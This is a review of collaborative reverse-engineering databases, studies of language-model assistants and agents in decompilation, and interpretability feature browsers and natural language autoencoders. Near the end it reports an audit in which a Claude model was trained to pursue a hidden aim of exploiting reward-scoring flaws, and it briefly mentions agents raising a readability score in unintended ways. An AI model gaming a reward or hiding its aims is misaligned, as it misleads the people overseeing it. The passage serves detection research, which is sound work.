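If they are using CollabREate and Ana renames the function first, the name `decrypt_packet` automatically appears in Ben's database. When Ben then types `crc32_packet`, it replaces Ana's name in both databases. Ben's name is the correct one, but if Ana had renamed the function after him, her name would have replaced his. Eagle and Vidas do not describe any warning for the person whose name is replaced.

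The result could be worse if Ana and Ben rename the function at almost the same moment. The server forwards each change to everyone except the person who made it, so Ana receives `crc32_packet` and Ben receives `decrypt_packet`. Each database now has the name the other person chose, and the two stay different until somebody renames the function again. This follows from the design that Eagle and Vidas published, but they do not discuss the case, and the software may have dealt with it in some way they left out.

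With Ghidra Server, the same disagreement goes like this:

1. Ana and Ben both check out version 4, in which the function is still `FUN_140001a30`.
2. Ben renames it `crc32_packet` and checks in his copy. Nobody else has checked anything in, so his copy becomes version 5.
3. Ana renames the function `decrypt_packet`, changes the type of its first argument, adds a comment to a different function, and checks in her copy.
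4. Ghidra finds version 5 and makes a copy of it. It adds Ana's comment and her argument type to the copy, because Ben changed neither.
5. Both analysts changed the function's name. Ghidra shows Ana the name in the latest version and the name in her own, and will not finish the check-in until she picks one.
6. The merged copy, with the name she picked, becomes version 6.

Ghidra shows the disagreement to the person who checked in last and leaves the choice to them, though they may know less about the function than the person who checked in first. Ana can compare the code in each version side by side, but if Ben left no comment, she has to ask him for his reason or guess it. If she keeps the name she chose, Ben's is still in version 5, but he won't see the change until he updates his copy. If they had both put their theories in a comment on the function, Ana could have kept both, because Ghidra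 offers to combine comments.

Ana faces the same choice in IDA Teams when she pulls Ben's version from the server. She can decline to merge and keep working in her own database unchanged, but she cannot publish her work until she merges his.

In BinSync, Ana's name for the function goes on her branch and Ben's goes on his, and nobody has to choose between them until somebody merges the branches. A third analyst can look at both and take Ben's. Of the three arrangements, only this one keeps both names in current use, so it suits a team whose members often make guesses that others should not have to accept. It also lets the disagreement continue indefinitely. Ana may go on writing comments about decrypted data while Ben writes about checksums, and the third analyst may take Ana's name because she is usually right.

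### Author, date and history

The tools differ in how much they record about a change:

| System | What it records | Where an analyst could put a reason or a doubt |
|---|---|---|
| IDA Sync | The change, stored on the server | A comment in the code |
| CollabREate | With a database, every change and its ID number | A comment in the code |
| Ghidra Server | Each version, with its time, user and check-in comment | The check-in comment, or a comment or bookmark in the program |
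| IDA Teams | Each commit, with its date, author, email address and message | The commit message, or a comment in the code |
| BinSync | A Git commit for each change, with author and date | A comment in the code |

None of their developers describes a field for the analyst's confidence or evidence. A commit message could give a reason, but in IDA Teams it covers everything the analyst has changed since the last commit. From Hex-Rays' example, "Renamed crypto helpers and annotated the dispatcher", a colleague would learn what changed but not why. Ghidra's bookmarks attach a category and a short description to an address, so a team could agree on a category called "unverified" to help readers find the guesses. This would work only if people remembered to add the bookmark and to remove it after testing the name.

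When a database doesn't record how confident analysts were in each name, their colleagues have to judge the name by who wrote it. CollabREate's publishing restrictions and BinSync's selective merging both make this easier. Judging by author is reasonable for a team whose members know each other well, but someone who joins six months later may not know which analysts were the experts.

Wong's participants recorded many of their reasons in the wiki. A well-kept page showed what an analyst had found and how, so a successor could follow the work without repeating it. But the page is not attached to an address in the binary, so someone who comes across `crc32_packet` in Ghidra has to know that a page about it exists and then find it.

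Wong proposes adding a provenance record to each Ghidra Server commit, listing in order what the analyst did in the disassembler. SensorRE, a plug-in for Binary Ninja, already draws such a record as a tree, with a new branch wherever the analyst tried a different approach, and lets colleagues replay the steps. With this record, Ana could see that Ben had looked at the table just before he renamed the function. She would still have to work out what he had noticed there, and if he had tested his idea in a separate debugger, the record would not include the test. The BinSync developer, writing in 2026 about supervising AI agents, wants future tools to show what evidence an agent used.

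### Time saved and errors spread

Wong's participants thought that sharing made them more efficient, but she did not measure how long anything took. She interviewed eight people from one government department, who described their own projects from memory and had to keep many details confidential. As Wong points out, they may also have been reluctant to talk about failures. The estimate that duplicated work is wasted nine times out of ten is one person's impression. Because all the teams worked side by side, the interviews are little guide to how much a shared database helps people who work apart. One participant insisted that working remotely "just doesn't work", and Wong suggests that researchers find out which parts of the job make it unsuitable for remote work.

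The documentation explains what each tool does when people use it as intended. Readers can infer from it that a wrong name may replace a right one, but not how often that happens or whether anyone reads the check-in comments. A researcher could answer some of these questions from the histories that the tools keep. With access to a team's Ghidra repository, they could count how many functions two people had named differently, how many names a second person later changed, and how long a wrong name lasted before someone corrected it. Neither Wong nor the tools' developers report such counts.

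A database's history cannot show how much time sharing saved, because it does not record the work that people avoided. Measuring that would require comparing teams of the same size with and without a shared database, since three people who divide up a program may well finish sooner than one even if they never see the names the others give to functions.

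## Experiments with language-model assistants in reverse engineering

Two groups of researchers have compared how well people understand decompiled code with and without supplied names, although the names came from software rather than a colleague. One group showed participants code in which a program had already named the variables. The other gave participants a language model that named and explained functions on request.

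Many reverse engineers already use language models. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues surveyed 153 people who had used them for reverse engineering. About 64% asked the models to summarise functions, 28% to rename variables, 23% to rename functions and 17% to look for vulnerabilities. When asked whether models were useful, 36 people said yes, 13 said no and 104 said sometimes. Respondents complained of wrong answers that wasted their time and of vague explanations, especially for large or heavily mathematical functions. The researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts, and 43% of the respondents were students, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

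### Two programs, one with a model's help

Fifty-one of the respondents took part in an experiment, and the researchers kept the results of 48. Half of these called themselves experts and averaged six years' experience, while the other half called themselves novices and averaged two. Each person studied two stripped programs and explained in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. One program was a server that exchanged encrypted messages and protected its administrator's password with a key derived from the clock. The other was an encrypted file manager. A user could exploit one of its commands to view a hash of the administrator's key, stored in a file in the administrator's folder. The program derived each key from only two bytes, so an attacker had at most 65,536 keys to try.

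Both programs had 26 functions, one with 427 lines of code and the other with 461. Without the model, participants scored about equally well on both. For each person, the researchers chose one program at random and switched the model on for that program only. Everyone worked in IDA Pro, without a debugger. With the model on, they could right-click a function to have the model summarise it, name it, rename its variables, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. They could also type questions into a chat box. The right-click commands sent the model the decompiled text of that one function. Participants could choose between several models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the default was GPT-4o.

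Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, mainly by checking whether it mentioned particular details. They agreed on 753 of 768 individual points. Basque and colleagues divide the score by the time taken in minutes and call the result the understanding rate. Someone who earns four points in an hour has a rate of 0.067.

### Novices gained and experts did not

With the model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, an increase of about 98% calculated from unrounded rates (p = 0.03). The experts' rate rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' rate without the model as 0.06, which would make their gain much smaller. But the scores printed beside that figure match the averages for all sessions, so 0.06 is probably an average over sessions with and without the model.

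Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices who had the model and experts. With 24 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. The rate also rises if a person reaches the same score sooner, and the paper does not report how much of the gain came from higher scores rather than shorter sessions.

The scoring probably favoured the model too. Five of the 14 details that earned points were names of standard algorithms, such as AES or Base64. Models are good at recognising these, and a novice could earn the point by copying the name into the explanation. One novice said the model had spotted the Base64 and encryption routines almost instantly, which left more time for the interesting parts of the program. That time saving is useful on the job, but it is weak evidence that the novice could now recognise the cipher.

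On four functions that implemented standard algorithms, experts with the model were at least 248% faster, by the paper's calculation (its abstract gives "up to 2.4×"). On two functions with custom logic they were at least 314% slower, and they returned to one of these, a request handler, up to 14 times more often. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, compares this with a trial by the evaluation organisation METR, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

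The timing of questions seemed to matter more than their number. The ten people with the highest rates asked the model 29 questions on average and the ten with the lowest asked 37, not a significant difference. But nine of the top ten finished asking about a function during their first visit to it, and they averaged 1.7 questions per function against 3.4 for the bottom ten. Basque and colleagues conclude that models help most when someone first looks at a function. Alternatively, people who understood the first answer may have had no reason to ask again.

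### Names written by hand and names written by the model

The study's software recorded every name, type and comment, and whether the model had entered it directly. Without the model, experts added 54 annotations on average and novices added 41. With the model, the averages were 84 and 67, counting both the model's annotations and the person's. These are increases of 56% and 63%, although the abstract reports "at least 66%".

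Participants who added more annotations by hand tended to understand the program better (p = 0.01), but the number of annotations the model added was not significantly related to understanding (p = 0.34). The researchers counted a name as handmade even if the participant typed it after reading the model's summary.

Basque and colleagues hypothesize that naming a function is part of understanding it, because the analyst has to commit to a theory of what the function does, and that the analyst can skip this step when the model supplies the name. If they are right, shared databases have a similar problem, because readers did not come up with their colleagues' names either. A newcomer could open a database in which every function is correctly named and still have to do most of the work of understanding the code.

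The correlation does not show whether naming aids understanding, because participants chose what to name and how. Understanding may come first, since someone who has worked out that a function decodes Base64 can then name it. Persistence could also explain the correlation, since someone who keeps working for another half hour will probably write more names and find more of the answer.

The model's annotations are even harder to interpret. Their number depends on how often a person clicked the command, and people may click most when they are stuck, which could hide a small benefit from each name. The model could also add annotations in only 48 of the 96 sessions, which leaves less data for detecting a relation. Finally, finding a significant relation for handmade names but not for the model's names does not show that the two relations differ, and Basque and colleagues do not report a test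 of that difference.

Researchers found that people who read the model's summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves tended to have higher understanding rates, with a correlation of 0.40. Such renaming occurred 154 times. The result fits the idea that naming a function helps people understand it, but they may rename it because the summary has already made sense to them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants to three groups that all see the same summaries. One group would have to type its own names, another would receive names from the model, and the third would keep IDA's placeholders.

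*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a related experiment on source code, in which 35 people looked for planted errors. They found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They were also fastest with their own code. This supports the view that doing the work builds understanding, though people may also remember their own wording and notice when it has changed. Their score on the model-assisted code was closer to their score on their own code than to their score on unfamiliar code, so they still learned something from working with a model. Naming a function in a binary takes far less effort than writing one, and the benefit may be smaller too.

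### How often the names were right

Basque and colleagues compared function names with the originals and accepted any name with the same meaning, such as `handle_connection` for `handle_request`.

| Functions | Model's names correct | People's names correct | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement known algorithms | 85% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% | 0.82 |

*Decompiling the Synergy* calls the first difference significant, but its reported p-value of 0.4 is far above its own threshold of 0.05. The researchers say they give effect sizes only for significant results, and they give one here, so they may have meant 0.04. A copy of the paper on a co-author's website also has 0.4, and the researchers do not release the individual data, so readers cannot recalculate the value. The 85% is encouraging, but until somebody corrects the p-value, it is weak evidence that models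 name standard algorithms better than people do.

With each function weighted equally, the model's names were right for about 64% of the 50 functions and people's names for about 65%. The model was stronger on standard algorithms and apparently weaker on code specific to one program, which is usually what an analyst is hired to explain.

The figure for people is also a rare measurement of how often names assigned by hand are correct. About a third did not match the original meaning, even in small programs with no deliberate obfuscation. Some may have been early guesses that participants never corrected because they had already found the answer, but analysts also leave such guesses in real databases.

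A name can also be nearly right. In slides for their talk, Basque and colleagues show a decompiled function that the model summarised as decrypting a block with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. They also call the cipher TEA, but the code on the slide uses a running total to choose parts of the key, as in XTEA, a later version of the cipher. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only needed the function's general purpose, but a standard TEA decryptor written from the name would produce nonsense.

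The slides report three detected hallucinations in 1,517 model responses. The count includes only cases where a participant's final explanation described something that did not exist, so it excludes wrong names and would miss inventions that participants ignored. In all three cases, the model reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a type of memory error, when asked to look for vulnerabilities. The three participants who believed these reports spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned and submitted wrong solutions. Use of the vulnerability command was generally associated with lower scores.

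In the paper, 20% of explanations contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from people working without the model. EURECOM's summary says that participants followed false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions, which the paper does not support.

### What readers do with names they are given

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested adding predicted names and types to decompiled code before people read it. Forty people, including 30 students and nine professionals, answered two questions about each of four short functions. For each function, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the ordinary output of the Hex-Rays decompiler or the same output with variable names and types from DIRTY. DIRTY is a machine-learning program trained to predict the names and types that the original programmer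 used. It isn't a chat model and gives no explanations.

DIRTY's names did not significantly change correctness or speed. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 7% lower with the names, but the uncertainty range is from about 40% lower to 45% higher. People took 26 seconds longer on average, also with a wide margin of error. The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

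The average also combines functions on which the names had opposite effects. One function takes a tree, a second function and some extra data, and calls the second function on every item in the tree. DIRTY identified the tree correctly but gave the second argument the vague name `e` and labelled the third, the extra data, as a comparison function. Nearly everybody who saw the plain output could say which argument was which, while almost half of those who saw DIRTY's names got it wrong (p = 0.01). Both groups could see the line that made the call. Participants who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each argument, and those who answered wrongly said they had relied on the names. This is direct evidence that a wrong name can be worse than a placeholder.

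On another function, which joins two file paths, people did better with DIRTY's names. The questions were about an argument that DIRTY had named `str`, a common name for a piece of text.

Most participants preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's, whether or not the names helped them. Participants who answered wrongly also rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did. For a function that performs arithmetic on a block of bytes, participants answered better and faster with DIRTY's version, yet often said its types had hindered them. Asking users which output they like best therefore does not measure comprehension. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), for example, reports that its new decompilation method received the most votes from 12 people, who chose the code with the most helpful names and comments and the code that best helped them understand the function.

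Developers of naming tools usually measure success by comparing the recovered names with the originals. BLEU and Jaccard similarity both count shared pieces of text, so they treat `size` and `length` as completely different. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. Yang and colleagues calculated how these scores related to the time people took and the number of correct answers they gave:

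| Measure of similarity to the original names | Correlation with time taken | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Ratings of variable names by 12 expert programmers | 0.26 | −0.12 |

If similarity to the original helped readers, the first column would contain negative numbers and the second positive ones. Only BERTScore's relation to correctness has the expected sign. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not reflect comprehension. Their own results contradict their stronger claim that there was "no significant correlation", since several correlations are significant but have the wrong sign.

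The table's correlations are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because they rest on only four functions, each with one score from each automatic measure. If DIRTY happened to recover names best in the most difficult function, high scores would coincide with slow answers even if the names were useful. BLEU and two other measures gave identical correlations, as happens when measures rank the four functions in the same order. The result is a good reason to test names on readers, but it cannot show that names closer to the originals make code harder to read. Automatic scores for labels on neural network features may also fail to reflect how well the labels help readers, which researchers seldom test.

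### Assistants inside IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja

The assistant in the 2026 experiment responded to one command at a time. The main decompilers now also connect to agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of steps. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets language models operate other software.

Hex-Rays' *Agentic IDA with idalib* describes an official MCP server that works with Claude Code, Codex and other agents. The agent can attach to a database that a person already has open, or start IDA without a window. It can also write and run its own Python scripts on the binary. Hex-Rays separately sells an add-on called Assist, an agent that works inside IDA. Binary Ninja 6.0 includes its own MCP server, according to its September 2026 release post. For Ghidra, the package index PyPI lists a community server, MCPyGhidra.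 Glama's *IDA Pro MCP*, a directory page for a community IDA server, warns that models are especially unreliable when they convert between integers and bytes, which reverse engineers do constantly.

Binary Ninja's own assistant, Sidekick, keeps a better record of its changes than most of the collaboration tools. According to the Binary Ninja product page, it groups related changes into a transaction with a description and a time, and shows each old value beside the new one. In one example, the log shows `sub_418754` renamed to `recv_msg_userauth_request`. The user can reverse any transaction unless that would overwrite later work. A colleague could therefore find every name that came from one request and remove them all at once.

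According to Binary Ninja's *MCP Server*, Sidekick also begins each new chat with a summary of earlier ones, including recent evidence and open questions. The databases that Wong's teams shared had no regular place for either. But a model writes the summary, and an error in it would reach every later chat, much as `decrypt_packet` appeared in every caller. These descriptions come from the vendor and include no measure of the summaries' accuracy.

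An agent connected to a decompiler may not save its findings in a shared database. In *Binary Ninja for Agents*, banteg (2026) describes using Ghidra on an earlier project without opening its window or creating a Ghidra project. Someone who works this way may keep the agent's conclusions in a chat log or a text file, where a colleague who opens the binary will not see them.

### When agents do the analysis

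Zion Basque, who led the 2026 experiment, is also the BinSync developer quoted in the previous section. In his post of 30 July 2026 on the Hex-Rays blog, he describes a hacking contest at which his teammates had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, operate IDA Pro, and none of them had a decompiler open themselves. Each person supervised agents on several problems at once, suggesting approaches, rejecting attacks that did not work and repairing the agents' tools.

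Basque thinks this removes much of the need for BinSync's original design. Agents can translate between decompilers' formats without a common format, although having one helps slightly. They also rarely need each other's help. In his team's early experiments, a single Codex agent could fully reverse engineer most of the binaries on a system, and several agents exploring separately did better than agents that passed findings to each other. There is less reason to write down a colleague's analysis if an agent can easily repeat it.

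People still have to supervise the agents, and Basque wants supervisors to have much of the information that BinSync recorded. They need to know which agents are stuck, what those agents have already tried and how far to trust their findings. Basque expects this to matter most for products such as device firmware, which contain many binaries. His team is now adapting BinSync's history, provenance and progress charts to agents.

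His account and his experiment involve different working arrangements. In the experiment, a model from 2024 saw one function at a time and a person decided what to do with the answer. An agent in 2026 can follow calls through the whole program, run scripts and check its own guesses. The finding that experts gained little may therefore no longer hold, but the post does not show how much of the change comes from better models and how much from better access to the tools. The post is one developer's report, published by a company that sells agent tools, and it gives no success rates. Outside contests, agents still have problems on long tasks. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) reports agents losing track of the task over many rounds, raising a readability score in unintended ways, introducing small errors into working code and giving inconsistent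 results.

In *SoK*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and 18 open-source projects that apply language models to reverse engineering, and found no common benchmarks. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from a better method or an easier test.

Poor records also do less harm in contests than in most reverse engineering. An attack either retrieves the hidden text or fails, so the team learns whether the agent was right without reading its notes. A malware analyst who reports that a program steals passwords may have no such test. The client has to trust the report, and another analyst may need to extend it a year later, when the agent's session is no longer available. That analyst would want to know which names a person had checked, and how.

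## Feature browsers from OpenAI Microscope to sparse autoencoder dashboards

A reverse engineer reads a program and colleagues' notes on it in the same window. Interpretability researchers read about a network's parts on websites called feature browsers, which give each neuron or feature its own page. The first of these sites displayed evidence but had nowhere for readers to record their interpretations.

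### From image neurons to attention heads

OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020, with pages for the neurons in the main layers of eight image-classification networks. A page showed photographs that strongly activated the neuron, beside an artificial image that a program had adjusted step by step to activate it as strongly as possible. OpenAI hoped that permanent public pages would help researchers study the same networks over many years. But somebody who worked out that a neuron detected curves had to publish the finding elsewhere and link to the page.

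Neuroscope, a website by the researcher Neel Nanda, did much the same for neurons in language models. Its pages showed the passages of real text that most activated a neuron. Readers could not add anything here either.

Johnny Lin's Neuronpedia let users contribute from the start. In 2023 it was a game in which players looked at the passages that most strongly activated a GPT-2 neuron, suggested explanations and voted on other people's. Many neurons had no good short explanation because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

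In October 2023 Anthropic published a dictionary for a small language model, with a browser whose pages described features instead of neurons. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the first tool they know of for ranking and exploring such features. For each feature, it showed passages with strong and weak activation and the output tokens that the feature made more or less likely. A second browser, in 2024, covered features of Claude 3 Sonnet, from dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Anthropic does not release that model's weights, so outsiders could read the examples but not try their own text. Readers could not add labels or comments to either browser. Other developers wrote open-source tools based on the 2023 design, and Neuronpedia combined similar pages with live tests and a way to change the model's output.

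The next interface, published in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), was a set of interactive attribution graphs showing how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku act on a single prompt. Each item in a graph is a feature at one token of the prompt, with its weighted links to other items and the feature's own examples as evidence. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph links a feature for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

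Readers could explore these graphs but not change them. Neuronpedia announced its own graph tool in June 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. The tool's users can make graphs for their own prompts and group the features. That November, Neuronpedia's post *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced buttons for editing a graph's prompt to generate a new graph and for downloading a graph with its labels. A group of features belongs to only one graph, whereas when a reverse engineer renames a function, the new name appears throughout the program.

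In 2026 researchers also built a browser for attention heads, which need no dictionary. An attention head is a part of a network layer that copies information between tokens. For each token it scores that token and the earlier ones, and copies mostly from those with high scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that displays passages with these scores marked, charts that summarise each head's behaviour, and the pairs of features that account for a given score. Neuronpedia now has more than 36,000 such pages for heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), which describes links, embedding and downloads, but no way to label a head. Anthropic released its code as a reference implementation and warns on its *headvis* page that the code is unmaintained and closed to contributions.

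An attention head, like a neuron, has a stable address, but what it does can be hard to describe. Luger and colleagues studied one head that picks out the answer to multiple-choice questions and seems to do related things in other texts. They could not describe its behavior precisely enough to test the description on more passages.

### One dashboard, panel by panel

Neuronpedia calls the page for one feature a dashboard. One dashboard, based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (about 3.1 million tokens), has the label ["terms related to audio calibration and measurement variations"]. The page shows the message "No Known Activations" where the passages on which the feature is most active should be, so a reader cannot check the label against them. The page also gives an activation density above zero, so the feature was active somewhere, and the examples may be missing.

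The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature whose strongest activations are all on text about nuclear weapons. At lower activations, between 1.58 and 2.02, it activates on "troops", "attack" and "threat", which suggests international conflict in general. Another feature responds most to the Space Shuttle, but its weaker activations include a passage about someone being "shuttled" from one place to another. Kerrigan and colleagues note that weak activations tend to be noisier and less important than strong ones. But if a feature is only weakly active on the prompt a researcher is studying, a label based on its top passages may not apply there.

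Top passages can also miss part of what a unit does. None of the top passages for the answer-selection head contained a multiple-choice question, because such questions are rare in the sample. The sample may also not suit the model. When Neuronpedia's staff made dashboards for a small model trained only on Python code, ordinary Python files gave uninterpretable top passages (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The files contained words that the model had never seen in training, and the passages became easier to interpret once the staff removed or replaced those words.

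The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. In the audio example it is 0.044%, or about one token in 2,300. It depends on the texts as well as the feature. The audio dashboard uses a general collection of text, while the dashboard for a feature labelled "the concept of drift" in Google's Gemma 3 27B uses conversations with chatbots, according to Neuronpedia. A feature for polite requests would probably look much more common in the conversations. The density counts barely active and strongly active tokens equally. Kerrigan and colleagues instead report the share of texts that contain at least one active token. A feature that was active exactly once in every 128-token passage would score 100% on their measure but have an activation density of 0.8%.

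Two lists show which output tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The software computes them by multiplying the feature's decoder column, the direction it stands for, by the matrix that the network uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. This leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so the lists are most reliable for features near the end of the network. Each list always contains ten tokens, whether or not any of them matters. In the audio example, the values range only from 0.08 for the top promoted token, "ikh", to 0.07 for the tenth, "ildo", so no token stands out. Two of the ten, "drift" and "systematic", fit a label about measurement, and a reader who has just seen that label will probably notice them and ignore the other eight.

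GPT-4o mini wrote the label in the audio example, and another labelling method might have worded it differently. For the Python model, Neuronpedia's existing methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", while a method written for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". In November 2025 Neuronpedia regenerated many labels for Google's Gemma 2 models with a newer method, so a researcher who cites a feature by its label should probably name the method too.

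A feature may activate on only some of the texts that fit its label, even when the label scores well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that were inactive on all the new passages generated to activate them, although their labels scored over 0.9 on an automatic test. In three cases the problem may be the passages, because they began with the text meant to activate the feature.

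The live test lets a reader type a sentence and see where the feature is active. It is the quickest way to challenge a label, but a failed test is hard to interpret because a feature's activation on a token depends on the earlier text, and a dashboard displays only a few tokens of each passage. Some users of Kerrigan's tool got different activations when they copied a snippet from the examples into the test box.

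A successful test can also make a description seem more complete than it is. Luger and colleagues suspected that one attention head attends from a place to whatever does not belong there. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing a country, four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. But some of the real passages they went back to were not about places, and others showed attention between places in the same region. They concluded that they had found only part of what the head does.

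Tests can also reveal limits that examples do not. Another head links the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, for example. The examples suggested it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it did so strongly only up to 1986.

Steering adds the feature's direction to the network's activations while it generates text, at a strength the user chooses. If the text turns towards the feature's topic, the direction can influence the output. But the network may not use that direction when it writes about the topic without steering, and at high strength almost any direction will alter or garble the text. Stanford researchers found in AxBench, one of the releases hosted on Neuronpedia, that simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. A feature that steers badly may therefore still have a good label.

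### Dashboards and project databases compared

The dashboard has most of the fields that reverse engineers use, but some of them work differently:

| Field | Project database in Ghidra | Neuronpedia dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | An address, which comes from the binary | A model, dictionary and index, which depend on how somebody trained the dictionary |
| Name | One current name, which appears wherever the code refers to the address | One or more labels |
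| Comment | Attached to a function or a single instruction | Attached to the feature as a whole |
| Links to other items | Cross-references that Ghidra finds in the code | Features with similar directions, and lists that users compile |
| History | Each change of name, with user and date, and numbered versions of the file | The method and model that produced each label |
| Author | The user who made the change | The model that wrote the label, and the account that requested it |
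| Conflicts | The second person to check in must choose between two names | Labels can stand side by side, and readers can vote on them |

Feature browsers differ from Ghidra most in their links. If Ghidra lists a cross-reference from one function to another, the first function refers to the second. Two features with similar directions may have related meanings, but the similarity does not show that either affects the other. The links in attribution graphs are closer to cross-references, but each graph covers only one prompt, so a researcher who wants to know everywhere a feature matters would have to generate many graphs.

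Comments are also less precise on a dashboard. The colleague who recognised the CRC-32 table could have attached a comment to the instruction that reads it. A Neuronpedia user who thinks the fourth passage contradicts the label has to explain in a general comment which passage they mean, and the passages may change when somebody regenerates the dashboard. The audio dashboard has no comments and is not in any list.

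The dashboard is better at showing evidence. A reader who doubts a feature's label can usually see a dozen passages beneath it, while checking a name like `crc32_packet` requires reading the function. The page also gives the dataset and the number of passages. But this evidence is about the feature in general. If someone chose a label after trying 20 sentences in the live test, the page has no regular place to list them, so a later reader would have to think of them again.

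### How researchers use dashboards

There seems to be little published research on how interpretability researchers work. Nobody appears to have logged which parts of a dashboard researchers read, as Mantovani and colleagues did for disassembled code, or to have compared a group given labels with a group not given them. The closest study is a pilot in which Kerrigan and colleagues watched five PhD students use SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that sort texts into categories.

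The students already knew about sparse autoencoders. Each joined a two-hour video call that included a tutorial, practice on another model, and 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology. The dictionary had 6,144 features. SAEfarer ranks them by how often the model is right or wrong on the articles that activate them, so a student could look for, for example, features associated with technology articles that the model mistakes for business.

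The students found the rankings helpful but wanted more context. A common request was to read the whole article, not just the snippet, because without it they could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the dataset had the article in the wrong category. Most wanted to see every feature active on a given text, and three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. Some questioned the dictionary itself, and one called SAEfarer a nice tool that would be limited by the quality of the autoencoders.

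The five students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, which corresponds to "good". This score does not show that they understood the model better. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure understanding, and in Yang's experiment with decompiled code, people's preferences were a poor guide to their comprehension. The pilot is useful as a list of what researchers miss in a dashboard, but it can't show whether one researcher's labels help another, because the paper describes no labels or shared notes in SAEfarer.

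### Explanations on request

A dashboard helps only if the dictionary has a feature for what the researcher needs to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that needs no dictionary. A natural language autoencoder writes a new description of an activation on request.

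It consists of two modified copies of the network under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes four or five short pieces of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to make the result as close as possible. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

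$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, $\bar{h}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many examples. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from the style of those summaries.

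The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. The researchers guessed that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and later found such examples. A researcher who had to choose which questions to ask about the model, or which features to look up, might not have thought of this.

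In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The model exploited known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for other agents. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the odd behaviours.

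Outside Anthropic, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on the open model Qwen3-8B. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Across tasks of this kind, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself, and this held for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model does not readily give when asked.

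The descriptions also contain invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit, but the phrase was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

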